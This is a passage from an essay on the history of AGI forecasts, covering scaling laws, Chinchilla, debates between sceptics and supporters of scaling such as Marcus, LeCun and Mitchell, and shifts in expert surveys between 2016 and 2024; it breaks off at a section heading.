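These gains are modest for such enormous increases in size, but their regularity impressed researchers. The trends held over more than six orders of magnitude, with no sign of deviation at the upper end. The design of the network hardly mattered by comparison. Varying the ratio of its width to its depth by a factor of 40 had only a slight effect on the loss. This was much what Sutton would have expected. But the formula is a curve fitted to experiments, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on deep learning theory, warns that it is a local empirical model whose slopes can differ between settings.

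### GPT-3 and a correction to the law

In May 2020, Brown, Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI described GPT-3 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). The model had 175 billion parameters, ten times more than any earlier model of its type. They tested whether it could do tasks it had not been specifically trained for. A user could type a few English words with their French translations, add one more English word, and let GPT-3 continue the text, with no change to its weights. On some tests, it did about as well as systems trained for that one task.

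GPT-3 had abilities that the scaling law could not have forecast, because the formula predicted a lower loss for a larger model but not which tasks the model could do. DeepMind had needed a separate network for every Atari game, whereas a single GPT-3 could translate, answer questions and write news stories that readers struggled to tell from human ones. Brown and colleagues also reported that it still did badly on some tasks, and that its scores on others were hard to interpret because a model trained on large parts of the web may have seen the test.

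GPT-3 and its immediate successors turned out to be too large for the amount of text their developers gave them. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) revisited how to divide a fixed amount of computation between a bigger model and more data. Kaplan and colleagues had recommended that developers with ten times the computation make the model 5.5 times bigger and use only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann's group trained over 400 models and concluded that both should grow equally, by a factor of about 3.2.

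The disagreement came partly from how Kaplan and colleagues scheduled training. Researchers gradually reduce the size of the changes they make to a model's weights during training, and the model does best if this reduction is timed to finish when the data does. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule for every model and measured losses partway through. These losses were higher than shorter runs with schedules matched to their length would have produced, which distorted the estimate of how much extra data helps. Many of their models were also very small.

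Hoffmann and colleagues tested their rule by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had four times as many parameters but was trained on only 300 billion tokens, using about the same amount of computation. Chinchilla outperformed Gopher on a large range of tasks. The result corrected the earlier scaling rule but left intact the main idea that more computation predictably lowers loss. The new rule also made text a potential bottleneck, because a hundredfold increase in computation would require about ten times as much text, compared with about three times under the old rule.

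The Chinchilla rule is to train a model on about 20 tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this ratio is best only for minimising loss on a fixed training budget. Developers now often train small models on far more text, because small models are cheaper to run.

Hoffmann and colleagues also used a more realistic formula, L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β. N is again the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and A, B, α and β are fitted numbers. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because nobody can know exactly what a writer will put next. Enlarging the model reduces only the middle term, so without more data the improvement eventually stops.

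### Predicting text and understanding it

Neither formula connects a particular loss to general intelligence, and nobody knew what loss, if any, would correspond to human-level ability. The loss is an average over billions of tokens, most of them ordinary, so a model can lower it by getting slightly better at common phrases while remaining very bad at something rare and important. AGI would also need abilities that text prediction measures badly or not at all, such as carrying out a long project without losing track.

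A lower loss is still a partial sign of intelligence, though. A model can't reliably predict the last line of a worked calculation without doing the calculation or something equivalent, and knowing who committed the crime helps it predict the end of a detective story. Supporters of scaling could reasonably hope that as the easy patterns ran out, further improvement would have to come from abilities like these. GPT-3 was some evidence for this, but it didn't guarantee that the process would continue all the way to AGI.

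The linguists Bender and Koller (2020) argued in *Climbing towards NLU* that a system trained only to predict strings could not even begin to learn meaning, however much text it got. They defined meaning as the relation between a piece of language and what its speaker intends to communicate. Training text contains the words but not the intentions or the world the words are about, so they concluded that the system has nothing from which to learn this relation.

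They illustrated this with a thought experiment that *The Octopus Test for Large Language Model AIs* later brought to a wider audience. Two English speakers stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns which messages tend to follow which, though it has never seen the islands. Eventually it cuts the cable and answers in place of one of the islanders. The other islander does not notice while they exchange small talk, but then writes that a bear is attacking and asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus does not know what a bear or a stick is, and it cannot give useful advice about a situation unlike any in the earlier messages.

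The argument was influential and disputed. *To Dissect an Octopus* traces the quarrel to a Twitter discussion in 2018 and reports that Bender and Koller's paper won a prize at the main computational linguistics conference in 2020. The paper's conclusion depends heavily on its definitions. The argument does not apply directly to a model that also learns from images, because such a model is not trained only on strings. The octopus also had just two people's messages to learn from, while an LLM trains on a great deal of writing about bears, sticks and weapons. An LLM might give good advice without grasping meaning in Bender and Koller's sense, and that may be enough if AGI is defined by what a machine can do.

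Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, was concerned less with any particular system than with how researchers judged progress. Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, described four fallacies that made them overconfident:

- **Narrow success is a step towards general intelligence.** Researchers assume that the two lie on one continuous path, but a system that gets better at one task may not be getting any closer to doing them all.
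- **What is easy for people is easy for machines.** Computers beat champions at Go long before robots could tidy a house, because people don't notice how much skill ordinary perception and movement take.
- **Human words describe what programs do.** *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2021), a report on a workshop where Mitchell spoke, gives the example of saying that a program which extracts information from texts is "reading" them. People then credit it with everything else that human readers can do.
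- **Intelligence is all in the brain.** If human thought depends on having a body, with its needs and feelings, then a disembodied network may lack something essential.

Mitchell thought the cycle of AI springs and winters came partly from how little anyone understood about intelligence. Her first point directly challenges the scaling hypothesis, because a smooth curve strongly suggests one continuous path. However, the hypothesis could still be true even if that inference is unreliable. She cited "conversational companions" as a technology that had proved much harder than expected, but within two years millions of people were talking to chatbots. The fallacies are good reasons to be less certain, for confident sceptics as well. Someone who assumes that a task must be hard for machines because it takes human understanding is also judging difficulty by human standards.

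### Marcus's wall

Gary Marcus made a stronger claim in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, published in Nautilus in March 2022. He began with Hinton's 2016 prediction that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years, and his advice to stop training them. Marcus wrote that, six years later, deep learning had not replaced a single radiologist. He also mocked OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, for writing that "computers that can think" were only a few years away.

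Marcus objected that the measurements that improved with scale were of word prediction, which he did not think was the same as comprehension. He also argued that the scaling laws were observations that might stop holding, as Moore's law about computer chips arguably had. He thought there were already signs of this, because recent work from DeepMind and Google had found that larger models became more fluent without improving as much in truthfulness, reasoning or common sense.

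In one example, Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis gave GPT-3 a story about a thirsty person who absent-mindedly pours a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice. GPT-3 continued: "drink it. You are now dead."

Marcus wanted hybrid systems that combined neural networks with symbols, the explicit rules and variables of ordinary computer programs. Such rules work for any number, unlike his 1997 network. His best evidence for symbols was a 2021 contest at NetHack, a game that generates a new dungeon every time, so players cannot memorise the map. A purely symbolic program beat the best deep-learning entry by about three to one. One game is a small sample, though, and he admitted that symbolic systems had done poorly at recognising images and speech.

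Later models stopped making most of the mistakes that Marcus listed, so these were poor evidence of a permanent limit. Developers achieved this partly by making models larger and partly by training them on people's judgements of their answers. The second method supports his view that predicting text was not enough to make models trustworthy. Marcus later told Communications of the ACM that the essay was about why scaling would not lead to AGI. That claim is much harder to test than the one in the title, and later arguments about whether scaling has stalled also depend on it.

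### Gato and "The Game is Over"

Two months after Marcus's essay, DeepMind presented a system that seemed to extend the approach behind GPT-3 well beyond text. In *A Generalist Agent*, Reed, Żołna and colleagues (2022) described Gato, a single network trained on 604 tasks. With the same weights, it could play Atari games, caption images, chat, and stack blocks with a real robot arm.

To train Gato, DeepMind's researchers converted words, patches of images, button presses and robot joint movements into one long sequence of tokens, and trained the network to predict what came next. When the predicted tokens stood for an action, the game or robot carried it out, and the result became the next part of the sequence. Gato learned mostly by imitating recorded examples, including the play of other programs, so it did not learn each game by trial and error.

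Gato was broader than the Atari program of 2015, but not especially good at its tasks. *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) reports that it performed worse than specialist programs on tasks usually learned by trial and error, though it could sometimes transfer knowledge to tasks it had not seen. Transfer was the important question, because a general system should benefit from knowing many things. According to *Retrospectives on the Embodied AI Workshop* (2022), a review by researchers who work on robots and simulated agents, the results so far indicated that Gato did not fully benefit from its single shared network.

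Tristan Greene, a journalist, argued in an opinion piece that DeepMind's Gato was no step towards AGI. He compared it to a games console that stores 600 games, rather than a game that someone can play in 600 ways. Nando de Freitas, a research director at DeepMind and one of Gato's developers, replied on Twitter on 14 May 2022. His thread, reprinted in The Next Web's *DeepMind researcher claims new Gato AI could lead to AGI*, began, "My opinion: It's all about scale now! The Game is Over!"

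The rest of the thread was more careful. De Freitas listed what remained to be done: models had to become bigger, safer, more efficient and faster, with better memory, more kinds of input and innovative data. He wrote that solving "these scaling challenges" would deliver AGI. He called for research on memory in particular and dismissed "philosophy about symbols" because he thought large networks could create and use symbols on their own. He gave no date. His claim that the remaining problems were familiar engineering problems was still bold, but he did not say that Gato only needed to be larger.

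The coverage left out much of this. The headline of Al-Sibai's *Google Says It's Closing in on Human-Level Artificial Intelligence* presented one employee's opinion as a company announcement. The *Independent*, as quoted in Slashdot's *DeepMind Unveils 'Gato' AI*, reported that, according to de Freitas, Gato only had to be scaled up to rival human intelligence. Unlike Michael Jordan in 2014, de Freitas had supplied the dramatic phrase himself. A few years earlier, a researcher in his position would probably have avoided saying anything like it in public.

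Marcus answered in his newsletter and then at greater length in Scientific American's *Artificial General Intelligence Is Not as Imminent as You Might Think*. In the newsletter he acknowledged that de Freitas knew developers could not "just make the models bigger and hope for success". He objected that the results were unreliable. Gato produced three captions for a photograph of a pitcher who had just thrown a baseball. The first was correct, but the other two included players who were not in the picture. Marcus expected AGI to be decades away and predicted that AI would "likely experience a winter of deflated expectations". He wrote that investment would dry up if the problems with reliability and unusual cases remained.

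He also complained that companies now announced results by press release and avoided peer review. This was a fair worry about the field, but Gato was an odd example because its paper went through review on a public website.

Neither side could settle the argument with Gato. According to *Foundation Models in Robotics* (2023), it had only 1.2 billion parameters, less than a hundredth of GPT-3's total, so neither its mediocre scores nor its breadth showed whether a larger version would succeed. DeepMind had set out to test whether one agent could learn a large number of tasks and adapt to more with little extra data. O'Reilly's *Scaling False Peaks* judges that Gato passed this test, but distinguishes that result from the much larger claim of reaching AGI, which the experiment did not test.

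### LeCun's alternative

Yann LeCun thought human-level machines were a reasonable goal but larger language models were the wrong way to reach it. On 27 June 2022 he posted *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, a 62-page plan for a different kind of system. According to VentureBeat, he preferred the term "human-level intelligence" to AGI.

The plan started from three problems. Machines needed to learn how the world works, mainly by watching it as animals do, because trying things out in reality is slow and dangerous. They needed to reason and plan in a way compatible with the usual method of training networks. They also needed to do this at several levels of detail, from the next movement of a hand to a day-long journey.

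LeCun's design centred on a world model, a network that predicts what will happen next and what would happen if the machine took a particular action. The machine could use these predictions to compare plans before acting. An ordinary generative model has to predict every detail of what comes next, such as the position of each leaf on a tree in the wind, although most details are unpredictable and irrelevant. LeCun's network would instead turn what it observes into an abstract summary and predict only the next summary. He proposed stacking several of these predictors, with the higher ones predicting further ahead in less detail.

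This was a more developed version of the cake from his 2016 comparison. By 2022, language models had shown that a system could learn a great deal without labels, which he had said the field did not know how to do. But they had learned from text, and he wanted machines to learn from the physical world. Unlike Marcus, he stayed within deep learning. All the modules of his system were differentiable, meaning that the usual training method could pass its error signal back through them, and many could learn.

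LeCun offered a blueprint but no working system, so readers could not compare his design's performance with that of the models he criticised. In *Yann LeCun has a bold new vision for the future of AI*, Heikkilä and Heaven (2022) wrote that he had combined old ideas into a fresh path but raised "as many questions as he answers". Even so, one of the field's most prominent sceptics about LLMs had published a detailed plan for human-level machines and was no longer reticent about that goal.

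### What language researchers believed about one another

These arguments came from a few prominent people. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) surveyed a wider group of specialists in natural language processing (NLP), the part of AI that deals with human language, in May and June 2022. It asked whether they agreed with a series of statements, and then what percentage of their colleagues they thought would agree. It did not ask for dates, as the ESPAI round of the same year did.

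Of the 480 people who completed the survey, 327 had published at least two papers at the field's main venues in the previous three years. The results cover only these 327, who were about 5% of everyone who met that condition. Americans made up 58% of the group but only 35% of the members of the field's professional association, and there were few Chinese researchers. Nearly three-quarters of the group worked in universities, and 37% had found the survey through Twitter. The results are therefore a rough guide to what language researchers in general thought.

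Respondents were divided on AGI, with 58% agreeing that understanding its potential development, benefits and risks should be a significant priority for NLP researchers, and 57% agreeing that recent work on large models was a significant step towards it. Michael and colleagues deliberately left AGI undefined and told respondents to use the definition they thought the field should use, so some of the disagreement may have been about what the term means. A minority of 36% thought it plausible that decisions by AI systems could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war.

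Only 17% of respondents agreed that scaling up existing techniques, with any resources that could come to exist this century, would be enough to solve practically any important problem in NLP. This is compatible with the answers on AGI, since a significant step toward AGI need not be enough to reach it. But de Freitas's position, or something close to it, was unpopular among the people who knew language models best.

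Respondents also gave their views on an "NLP winter", in which funding and jobs in the field would fall by at least half from their peak. Thirty per cent expected one within ten years, though only 7% agreed without reservation, and 62% expected one within thirty years. A person could expect an NLP winter and still think that AI would flourish. Some respondents thought that NLP might merge with the rest of AI, and others may have expected a few rich companies to take over the research.

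Respondents were often wrong about their colleagues:

| Statement | Agreed | Average guess |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scaling up existing techniques can solve practically any important NLP problem | 17% | 47% |
| The field focuses too much on scale | 72% | 58% |
| The field focuses too much on benchmark scores | 88% | 65% |
| NLP should draw more on neighbouring sciences | 82% | 53% |
| A model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense | 51% | 49% |

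The 30-point gap on scaling was the largest in the survey. Part of it may come from the way people guess. Someone who is unsure tends to choose a figure near the middle, and all the wrong guesses in the table err in that direction. But half of the respondents thought that explicit representations of linguistic structure would be necessary for some important problems, and respondents as a whole underestimated that share by at least 12 points. Guessing near the middle cannot explain this error, because the true figure was already there. Respondents do seem to have thought that their field was more enthusiastic about scale than it was.

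The results on AGI and scaling have different implications for researchers' reticence. Respondents guessed fairly accurately that their colleagues were split on AGI. Those who avoided the subject in 2022 could still have feared an argument, but most had no reason to think that everyone else found it ridiculous, as Legg remembered people doing around 2007.

On scaling, the most likely explanation is that its supporters were easier to hear than its doubters. The companies that built the largest models had the most impressive results and plenty of publicity, while a university researcher who thought their approach was wrong might say so only to friends. If so, the sceptics were now often the ones who went unheard, whereas in 2015 it had been risky to express enthusiasm. But Michael and colleagues did not ask who had spoken publicly, so the doubters may have spoken up and attracted less attention.

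## 2023–2024: leading researchers change their minds, and survey dates move closer

The language researchers gave those answers in May and June 2022. On 30 November OpenAI released ChatGPT, a free chatbot based on a successor to GPT-3, and by one widely quoted estimate it had 100 million users within two months. A stronger model, GPT-4, followed on 14 March 2023. That spring Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the three people who shared the 2018 Turing Award for deep learning, said they had been wrong about how far away human-level machines were. The third, Yann LeCun, thought their new view was mistaken.

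### What changed Hinton's and Bengio's minds

In 2015 Hinton had expected human-level machines no sooner than 2070. In March 2023 he told CBS News that until quite recently he had thought general-purpose AI was 20 to 50 years away, and that it might now be 20 years or less. On 1 May *The New York Times* reported that he had left Google to speak freely about the dangers of AI. He told the paper he used to think machines smarter than people were "30 to 50 years or even longer away". Two days later, on Twitter, he gave a range of 5 to 20 years, "without much confidence".

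For much of his career Hinton assumed that the brain learns better than artificial networks do, so making networks more like the brain would improve them. By 2023 he suspected that the networks learn better, and he gave *MIT Technology Review* two reasons. First, the brain has about 100 trillion connections and the largest language models had perhaps a trillion, yet he said GPT-4 knew hundreds of times more than any one person, so the networks might have the better learning algorithm. Second, digital models can share what they learn faster than people, who have to pass on knowledge in words. If 10,000 copies of a network each study different material, their operators can combine the changes to the weights, and every copy then has what all the others learned.

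The comparison of connections suggests that networks store knowledge compactly, but not that they learn it quickly. GPT-4 had trained on far more text than anyone could read, and one of Marcus's oldest complaints was that networks need so much data. Hinton answered that a trained model can learn a new task from a few examples, as GPT-3 had done. His point about copies was as true of AlexNet as of GPT-4, so it can't explain why he changed his forecast in 2023. He based that change on his impression of what the newest models could do. He had long regarded explaining why a joke is funny as a test of understanding, and Google's PaLM could do it.

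Bengio first took a public step in March 2023, when he signed an open letter asking laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. In April he wrote that he probably would not have signed it a year earlier, but had changed his mind because AI progress had unexpectedly accelerated. Chatbots could now pass for people in conversation, and although they still reasoned poorly, he could no longer be confident that fixing this would take decades. In July he told a US Senate subcommittee that researchers had once thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, and that he and others now thought it could come within a few years or decades.

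In an essay that August, Bengio also explained why he had not worried sooner. He wrote that he had known the arguments about catastrophic risk for years but had avoided thinking about them because he wanted to feel good about his work. This differs from Ng's and LeCun's accounts of researchers' silence, which concerned reputation. If Bengio was right about himself, some researchers had avoided the subject even in private.

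Two researchers changing their minds is weak evidence about the whole field. Both admitted that progress had surprised them, which is a reason to doubt their new forecasts as well as their old ones, and Hinton's forecast about radiologists had also been premature. But neither had an obvious motive to exaggerate the danger of his life's work, and Hinton gave up a job to speak about it.

### Why LeCun and Melanie Mitchell did not move

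LeCun agreed that machines would one day match people. He thought language models would not be those machines, and in talks in early 2023 he added a mathematical argument to his plan of the year before. A language model writes one token at a time. Suppose that each token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, and that the model can't get back. The probability that an answer of n tokens is correct is then

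P = (1 − e)^n

If e is one in a thousand, a 100-token answer is correct about 90% of the time, a 1,000-token answer about 37% and a 5,000-token answer less than 1%. LeCun concluded that nobody could fix the problem without a major redesign.

The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that an error is equally likely at every step and that any error ruins the answer. The second assumption fails when a model corrects its mistakes. Developers later trained models to check their own working, and these models give correct answers many thousands of tokens long. LeCun could fairly reply that such training goes beyond the systems he was criticising, but it did not require the new architecture he had in mind.

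He also argued that text alone would never be enough. In early 2024 he estimated that the largest models trained on about 2 × 10^13 bytes of text. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry perhaps 20 million bytes a second, which comes to about 10^15 bytes, or 50 times as much. However, most of what a child sees in one second is the same as in the second before, and blind children learn to reason and talk without any visual data.

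LeCun also opposed precaution. He told the BBC in June 2023 that asking how to make human-level AI safe was like asking someone in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe, before anyone had invented one. Ng had made much the same argument when he compared such worries to fearing overpopulation on Mars. This argument assumes that engineers will be able to test early versions and correct their faults, as they did with jet engines. Bostrom and Russell had given reasons to think this might not be possible with a very capable machine.

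Melanie Mitchell, who had described the four fallacies in 2021, joined LeCun that month in a public debate in Toronto against Bengio and Tegmark, who argued that AI research poses an existential threat. Mitchell replied that the threat was speculative and that focusing on it drew attention away from harms AI was already causing. About two-thirds of the audience agreed with the motion before the debate, and slightly fewer did afterwards.

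Mitchell was also unconvinced by the test results that impressed others. A business school professor had reported that ChatGPT would have passed his final exam. When Mitchell rewrote a question it had answered well, keeping the problem but changing the story, it failed. In *Science* that July, she listed possible reasons for inflated scores: the test may have been in the training data, a model may do well on one wording and badly on another, and a test may contain accidental clues to the answers. Later that year, she and two colleagues gave GPT-4 a set of grid puzzles grouped by concept, similar to Chollet's but simpler. People solved 91% of them and GPT-4 about 33%.

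The low score was good evidence about GPT-4, whose exam results had suggested a much smaller gap. Newer models do very well on Chollet's original puzzles, so the score did not show a permanent limit. Mitchell thought people were reading too much into existing tests. She had given no date for AGI, and her argument did not require it to be distant.

### The statement of May 2023

On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority alongside other societal-scale ...". More than 350 people had already signed it. Hinton, Bengio, Russell, Sutskever and Legg were among them, but LeCun did not sign. The signatories also included the heads of the three best-known frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind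 and Dario Amodei of Anthropic.

The Center for AI Safety kept its *Statement on AI Extinction Risk* short because, as it explains, it can be "difficult to voice concerns about some of advanced AI's most severe risks". Researchers could sign without defending a timeline, a mechanism or a policy. The brevity also limits what anyone can infer from the signatures, because people who thought extinction very unlikely but worth preventing could sign alongside people who expected it within ten years.

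Hinton, Hassabis, Legg and LeCun had all signed the open letter of January 2015, which did not mention extinction. By 2023 all of them except LeCun had signed a much stronger statement. Some critics suspected AI companies of using such warnings to advertise the power of their products or to invite regulation that would burden smaller rivals. That suspicion is hard to apply to Hinton, who had just left Google, or to Bengio and Russell, who were university professors.

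The March letter had drawn a more mixed group. Gary Marcus still thought AGI was not close, but he signed because he considered unreliable systems dangerous in the hands of millions of people. Altman, by contrast, expected AGI fairly soon and signed the May statement, but his company kept training models.

### AGI enters the research literature

Researchers at Microsoft, which had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI, had early access to GPT-4. On 22 March 2023, Sébastien Bubeck and 13 colleagues published *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*. They wrote that GPT-4 could reasonably be viewed as "an early (yet still incomplete) version" of an AGI system. They defined AGI as a system with broad abilities, including reasoning, planning and learning from experience, at or above the human level.

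Standard benchmarks might have been in GPT-4's training data, so Bubeck's group made up unusual tasks. They asked GPT-4 to draw a unicorn in a programming language for diagrams, to prove in rhyme that there are infinitely many prime numbers, and to explain how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail stably. GPT-4 suggested arranging the eggs in a three-by-three square on the book and putting the laptop on top. For a more controlled test, they used 100 programming problems that a website had posted after GPT-4's training data ended. GPT-4 solved 38% at the first attempt, about the same as the site's human users.

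Bubeck's group also reported that GPT-4 often got sums such as 7 × 4 + 8 × 8 wrong when it had to answer at once. It scored only 58% with single-digit numbers. When they told it to write out the steps, it got nearly all the sums right, even with larger numbers. The group concluded that a system that produces one word at a time has trouble planning ahead.

Other researchers could not repeat the experiments because Microsoft had used an early version that OpenAI never released. The public version, which OpenAI had trained further for safety, gave different answers. Bubeck said in a talk that the unicorns got worse as the safety training went on. OpenAI had also not disclosed the training data, so outsiders could not check whether it included tasks similar to the supposedly new ones. Maarten Sap of Carnegie Mellon told *The New York Times* that big companies were using the format of a research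 paper for "P.R. pitches", and noted that the paper called its approach subjective and informal. These objections apply least to the programming test and most to the most famous examples, such as the unicorn, which depend on the researchers' choice of what to show.

In October Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a Google vice-president, and Peter Norvig went further in an article for the magazine *Noema*, "Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here". They argued that a system can be general without being highly skilled. Earlier systems did one task, while the best language models could discuss almost any topic, perform many kinds of task, work with images as well as text, use many languages, and follow instructions for new tasks. They compared these models to ENIAC, the American computer of 1945, which was slow and often broke down but is now recognised as the first general-purpose electronic computer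 because it could in principle run any program. They suggested that colleagues resisted the label partly from healthy scepticism about tests and partly from attachment to other theories of AI, a belief that people are special, or worry about the economic consequences.

In November, *Levels of AGI* proposed a scale that rates how well a system performs and, separately, whether it does so on a narrow task or a wide range of cognitive tasks. The paper came from a Google DeepMind group led by Meredith Ringel Morris that included Shane Legg, who had proposed the term AGI two decades earlier.

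| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General example in 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT |
| 2. Competent | At least the median skilled adult | Voice assistants such as Siri | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Programs that make images from text | None |
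| 4. Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | None |

On this scale ChatGPT was an "emerging AGI", which is close to what Agüera y Arcas and Norvig had claimed. But most people who ask when AGI will arrive mean something like level 2 or above, and no system had reached it. The two groups therefore disagreed only about which level should be called AGI, not about what the models could do. Morris's group did not provide a test for placing systems on the scale, and choosing the tasks for one would reopen the old dispute about what counts as general. Still, a laboratory whose founders had seemed eccentric for mentioning AGI was now publishing technical definitions of it, and its critics were arguing about the details.

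### Four rounds of the same survey

The best evidence on whether less famous researchers also changed their minds is ESPAI, the AI Impacts survey, because it has asked almost the same questions since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, covers the 2022 and 2023 rounds and appeared in a peer-reviewed journal in October 2025. The fourth round took place in December 2024, but AI Impacts didn't publish the results until September 2026, in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The Hungarian news site Portfolio gives the report's main figures.

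| Fieldwork | Where respondents had published | Respondents | Response rate | 50% year for HLMI | 50% year for FAOL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| May–June 2016 | NeurIPS, ICML (2015) | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2136 |
| June–August 2022 | NeurIPS, ICML (2021) | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| October 2023 | NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI, IJCAI, JMLR (2022) | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | The same six (2023) | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 2098 |

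As before, HLMI covers every task and FAOL covers every occupation. The 2024 response rate is based on all 2,052 people who replied to 19,874 invitations. AI Impacts then removed those it had invited by mistake, leaving 1,580.

Accounts of the 2022 round give the HLMI date as either 2059 or 2060, but both dates come from the same forecast. Grace (2022), in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, a post published the day after the survey closed, gave 37 years and the date 2059. The later, peer-reviewed paper by Grace and colleagues also gives 37 years but prints the date as 2060. Thirty-seven years from the summer of 2022 ends in the middle of 2059, so rounding probably explains the difference.

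### Why the date stood still and then jumped

Someone who expected HLMI in 2061 when asked in 2016, and then saw progress at the expected speed, would still say 2061 in 2022. An unchanged date therefore means that researchers on average were neither encouraged nor disappointed by progress. The expected wait shrank from 45 years in 2016 to 37 in 2022, mostly because six years had passed. It then fell by much more than the time that passed between surveys, to 24 years in 2023 and 18 in 2024.

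The stability of forecasts from 2016 to 2022 is surprising, because GPT-3 and the scaling laws appeared in those years. But most authors at NeurIPS and ICML did not work on language models, and even the specialists who did mostly doubted that scaling would be enough. Forecasts were also not entirely stable, since FAOL moved in the other direction, from 2136 to 2164. ChatGPT, GPT-4, the two open letters and the first serious political interest in regulating AI all came between the 2022 and 2023 rounds. The most likely explanation for the jump is that anyone could try the new chatbots, so researchers in other branches of AI saw for themselves what they had previously read about. But this is a guess, because the survey did not ask respondents why they chose their dates.

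The shift was probably real. AI Impacts invited authors from six venues in 2023 instead of two, but those who had published at the original two gave much the same answers as everyone else. The shift also appeared with both ways of asking the question. Among respondents who gave a number of years until HLMI, the estimate was 29 years in 2022, according to Grace, and 17 in 2023, according to Grace and colleagues. Among those who gave probabilities for fixed dates, it fell from 46 years to 34. Both estimates fell by 12 years, so the gap between them remained.

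Forecasts for specific tasks moved much less. Of the 32 tasks in both rounds, such as folding laundry or writing a bestselling novel, researchers expected 21 sooner and 11 later than before, and the average shift was one year. The date for a 10% chance of HLMI moved from 2029 to 2027, while the date for a 50% chance moved by 13 years. Some of this difference arises because tasks expected within a decade have less room to move. Even so, respondents seem to have revised their general outlook on AI more than their views on specific skills.

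Grace and colleagues also estimated the wait indirectly. They asked respondents how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they began working in it, and extended that rate into the future. The median answer was 19 years, much closer to the 24 years for HLMI than to the 93 for FAOL. This calculation assumes a constant rate of progress, but about 60% of respondents said progress had been faster in the second half of their careers.

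Hinton and Bengio had been in the news for months by October 2023 and may have influenced respondents' dates, but respondents' estimates of the danger did not rise. The share of researchers who gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad long-run outcome, such as human extinction, fell from 48% in 2022 to 38% in 2023. The mean fell from 14% to 9%, and the median stayed at 5%. Opinions about what would come after human-level AI hardly changed. The results table of Grace and colleagues shows that 29% of respondents in 2016 thought it likely that AI doing its own research would soon make technology advance more than ten times faster. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports the same share for 2023.

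Support for safety research had also grown. In 2016, respondents who thought Russell's problem was less valuable to work on than the field's other problems far outnumbered those who thought it was more valuable. By 2023 the two groups were nearly equal, at 30% and 31%. The share who wanted society to prioritize AI safety research more rose from 49% in 2016 to 70% in 2023 and 72% in 2024.

Even so, respondents were divided over whether progress should slow down. In 2024, Portfolio reports, 34% said that faster progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34% preferred slower progress, and 29% preferred the current speed. The share choosing "much slower" had risen from 5% to 9%. The median answer to the general question about extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power was 10%, up from 5% the year before, though the mean rose only from 16% to 18%. Because many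 people answer in round numbers such as 5% or 10%, a small shift in opinion can double the median.

### The people who did not answer

Most of the researchers AI Impacts contacted did not reply, and the response rate fell with every round. AI Impacts responds to the main criticisms in its *FAQ*, mostly with evidence from 2023. The *FAQ* cites an analysis of 199 surveys that found a median response rate of 26%, but suggests a rate of about 10% when more than 20,000 people are invited. A more recent survey of AI researchers, by O'Donovan and colleagues, had a response rate of 4%.

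A normal response rate can still produce a biased sample, so the stronger part of the reply concerns who chose to answer. The invitation said only that the survey was about "the future of AI progress", so people could not easily choose whether to take part based on their opinions about risk. In 2023 AI Impacts first offered $50 to 1,003 people and nothing to another 1,003, and after comparing the response rates it paid everyone. About 15% of those who looked at the questions left without answering any. Of those who answered at least one, 95% reached the end, so few can have quit in protest at questions about extinction.

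AI Impacts also checked whether people who already worried about AI had inflated the results. Only about 10% of respondents called the social effects of smarter-than-human machines a particular interest of theirs. Among those who had thought about the matter little or very little, the median estimate of the chance of extinction or a similar outcome was still 5%, so a small group of already worried respondents could not have produced the figure. AI Impacts did not report the same check for predicted dates, so this bias is harder to rule out there.

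People who took their first degree in Asia were 84% as likely to respond to the survey as the average person contacted, and they expected HLMI earlier than others did. If they had responded at the average rate, the survey's forecast date would have been slightly earlier.

Margaret Mitchell, the chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face (not to be confused with Melanie Mitchell), ignored her invitation to the survey because she does not do extra work for strangers who email her. She suspected that it attracted junior people with less email to answer. The data partly support her, since authors with more than 1,000 citations were 69% as likely as others to take part. But 59% of those who did gave at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome, against 58% of all respondents, so their lower participation cannot have changed that result much. Among people with over 20 years in the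 field, the share was somewhat lower, at 48%. Mitchell also objected that AI Impacts left out the conferences on AI and ethics, which more replies from the people it invited would not fix.

In 2024 AI Impacts gave people who declined its survey a link where they could explain why. Twelve did, and two of them said they declined partly to prevent consequences they expected from such research. Twelve responses are too few to estimate how common this motive was.

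### The charge of leading questions

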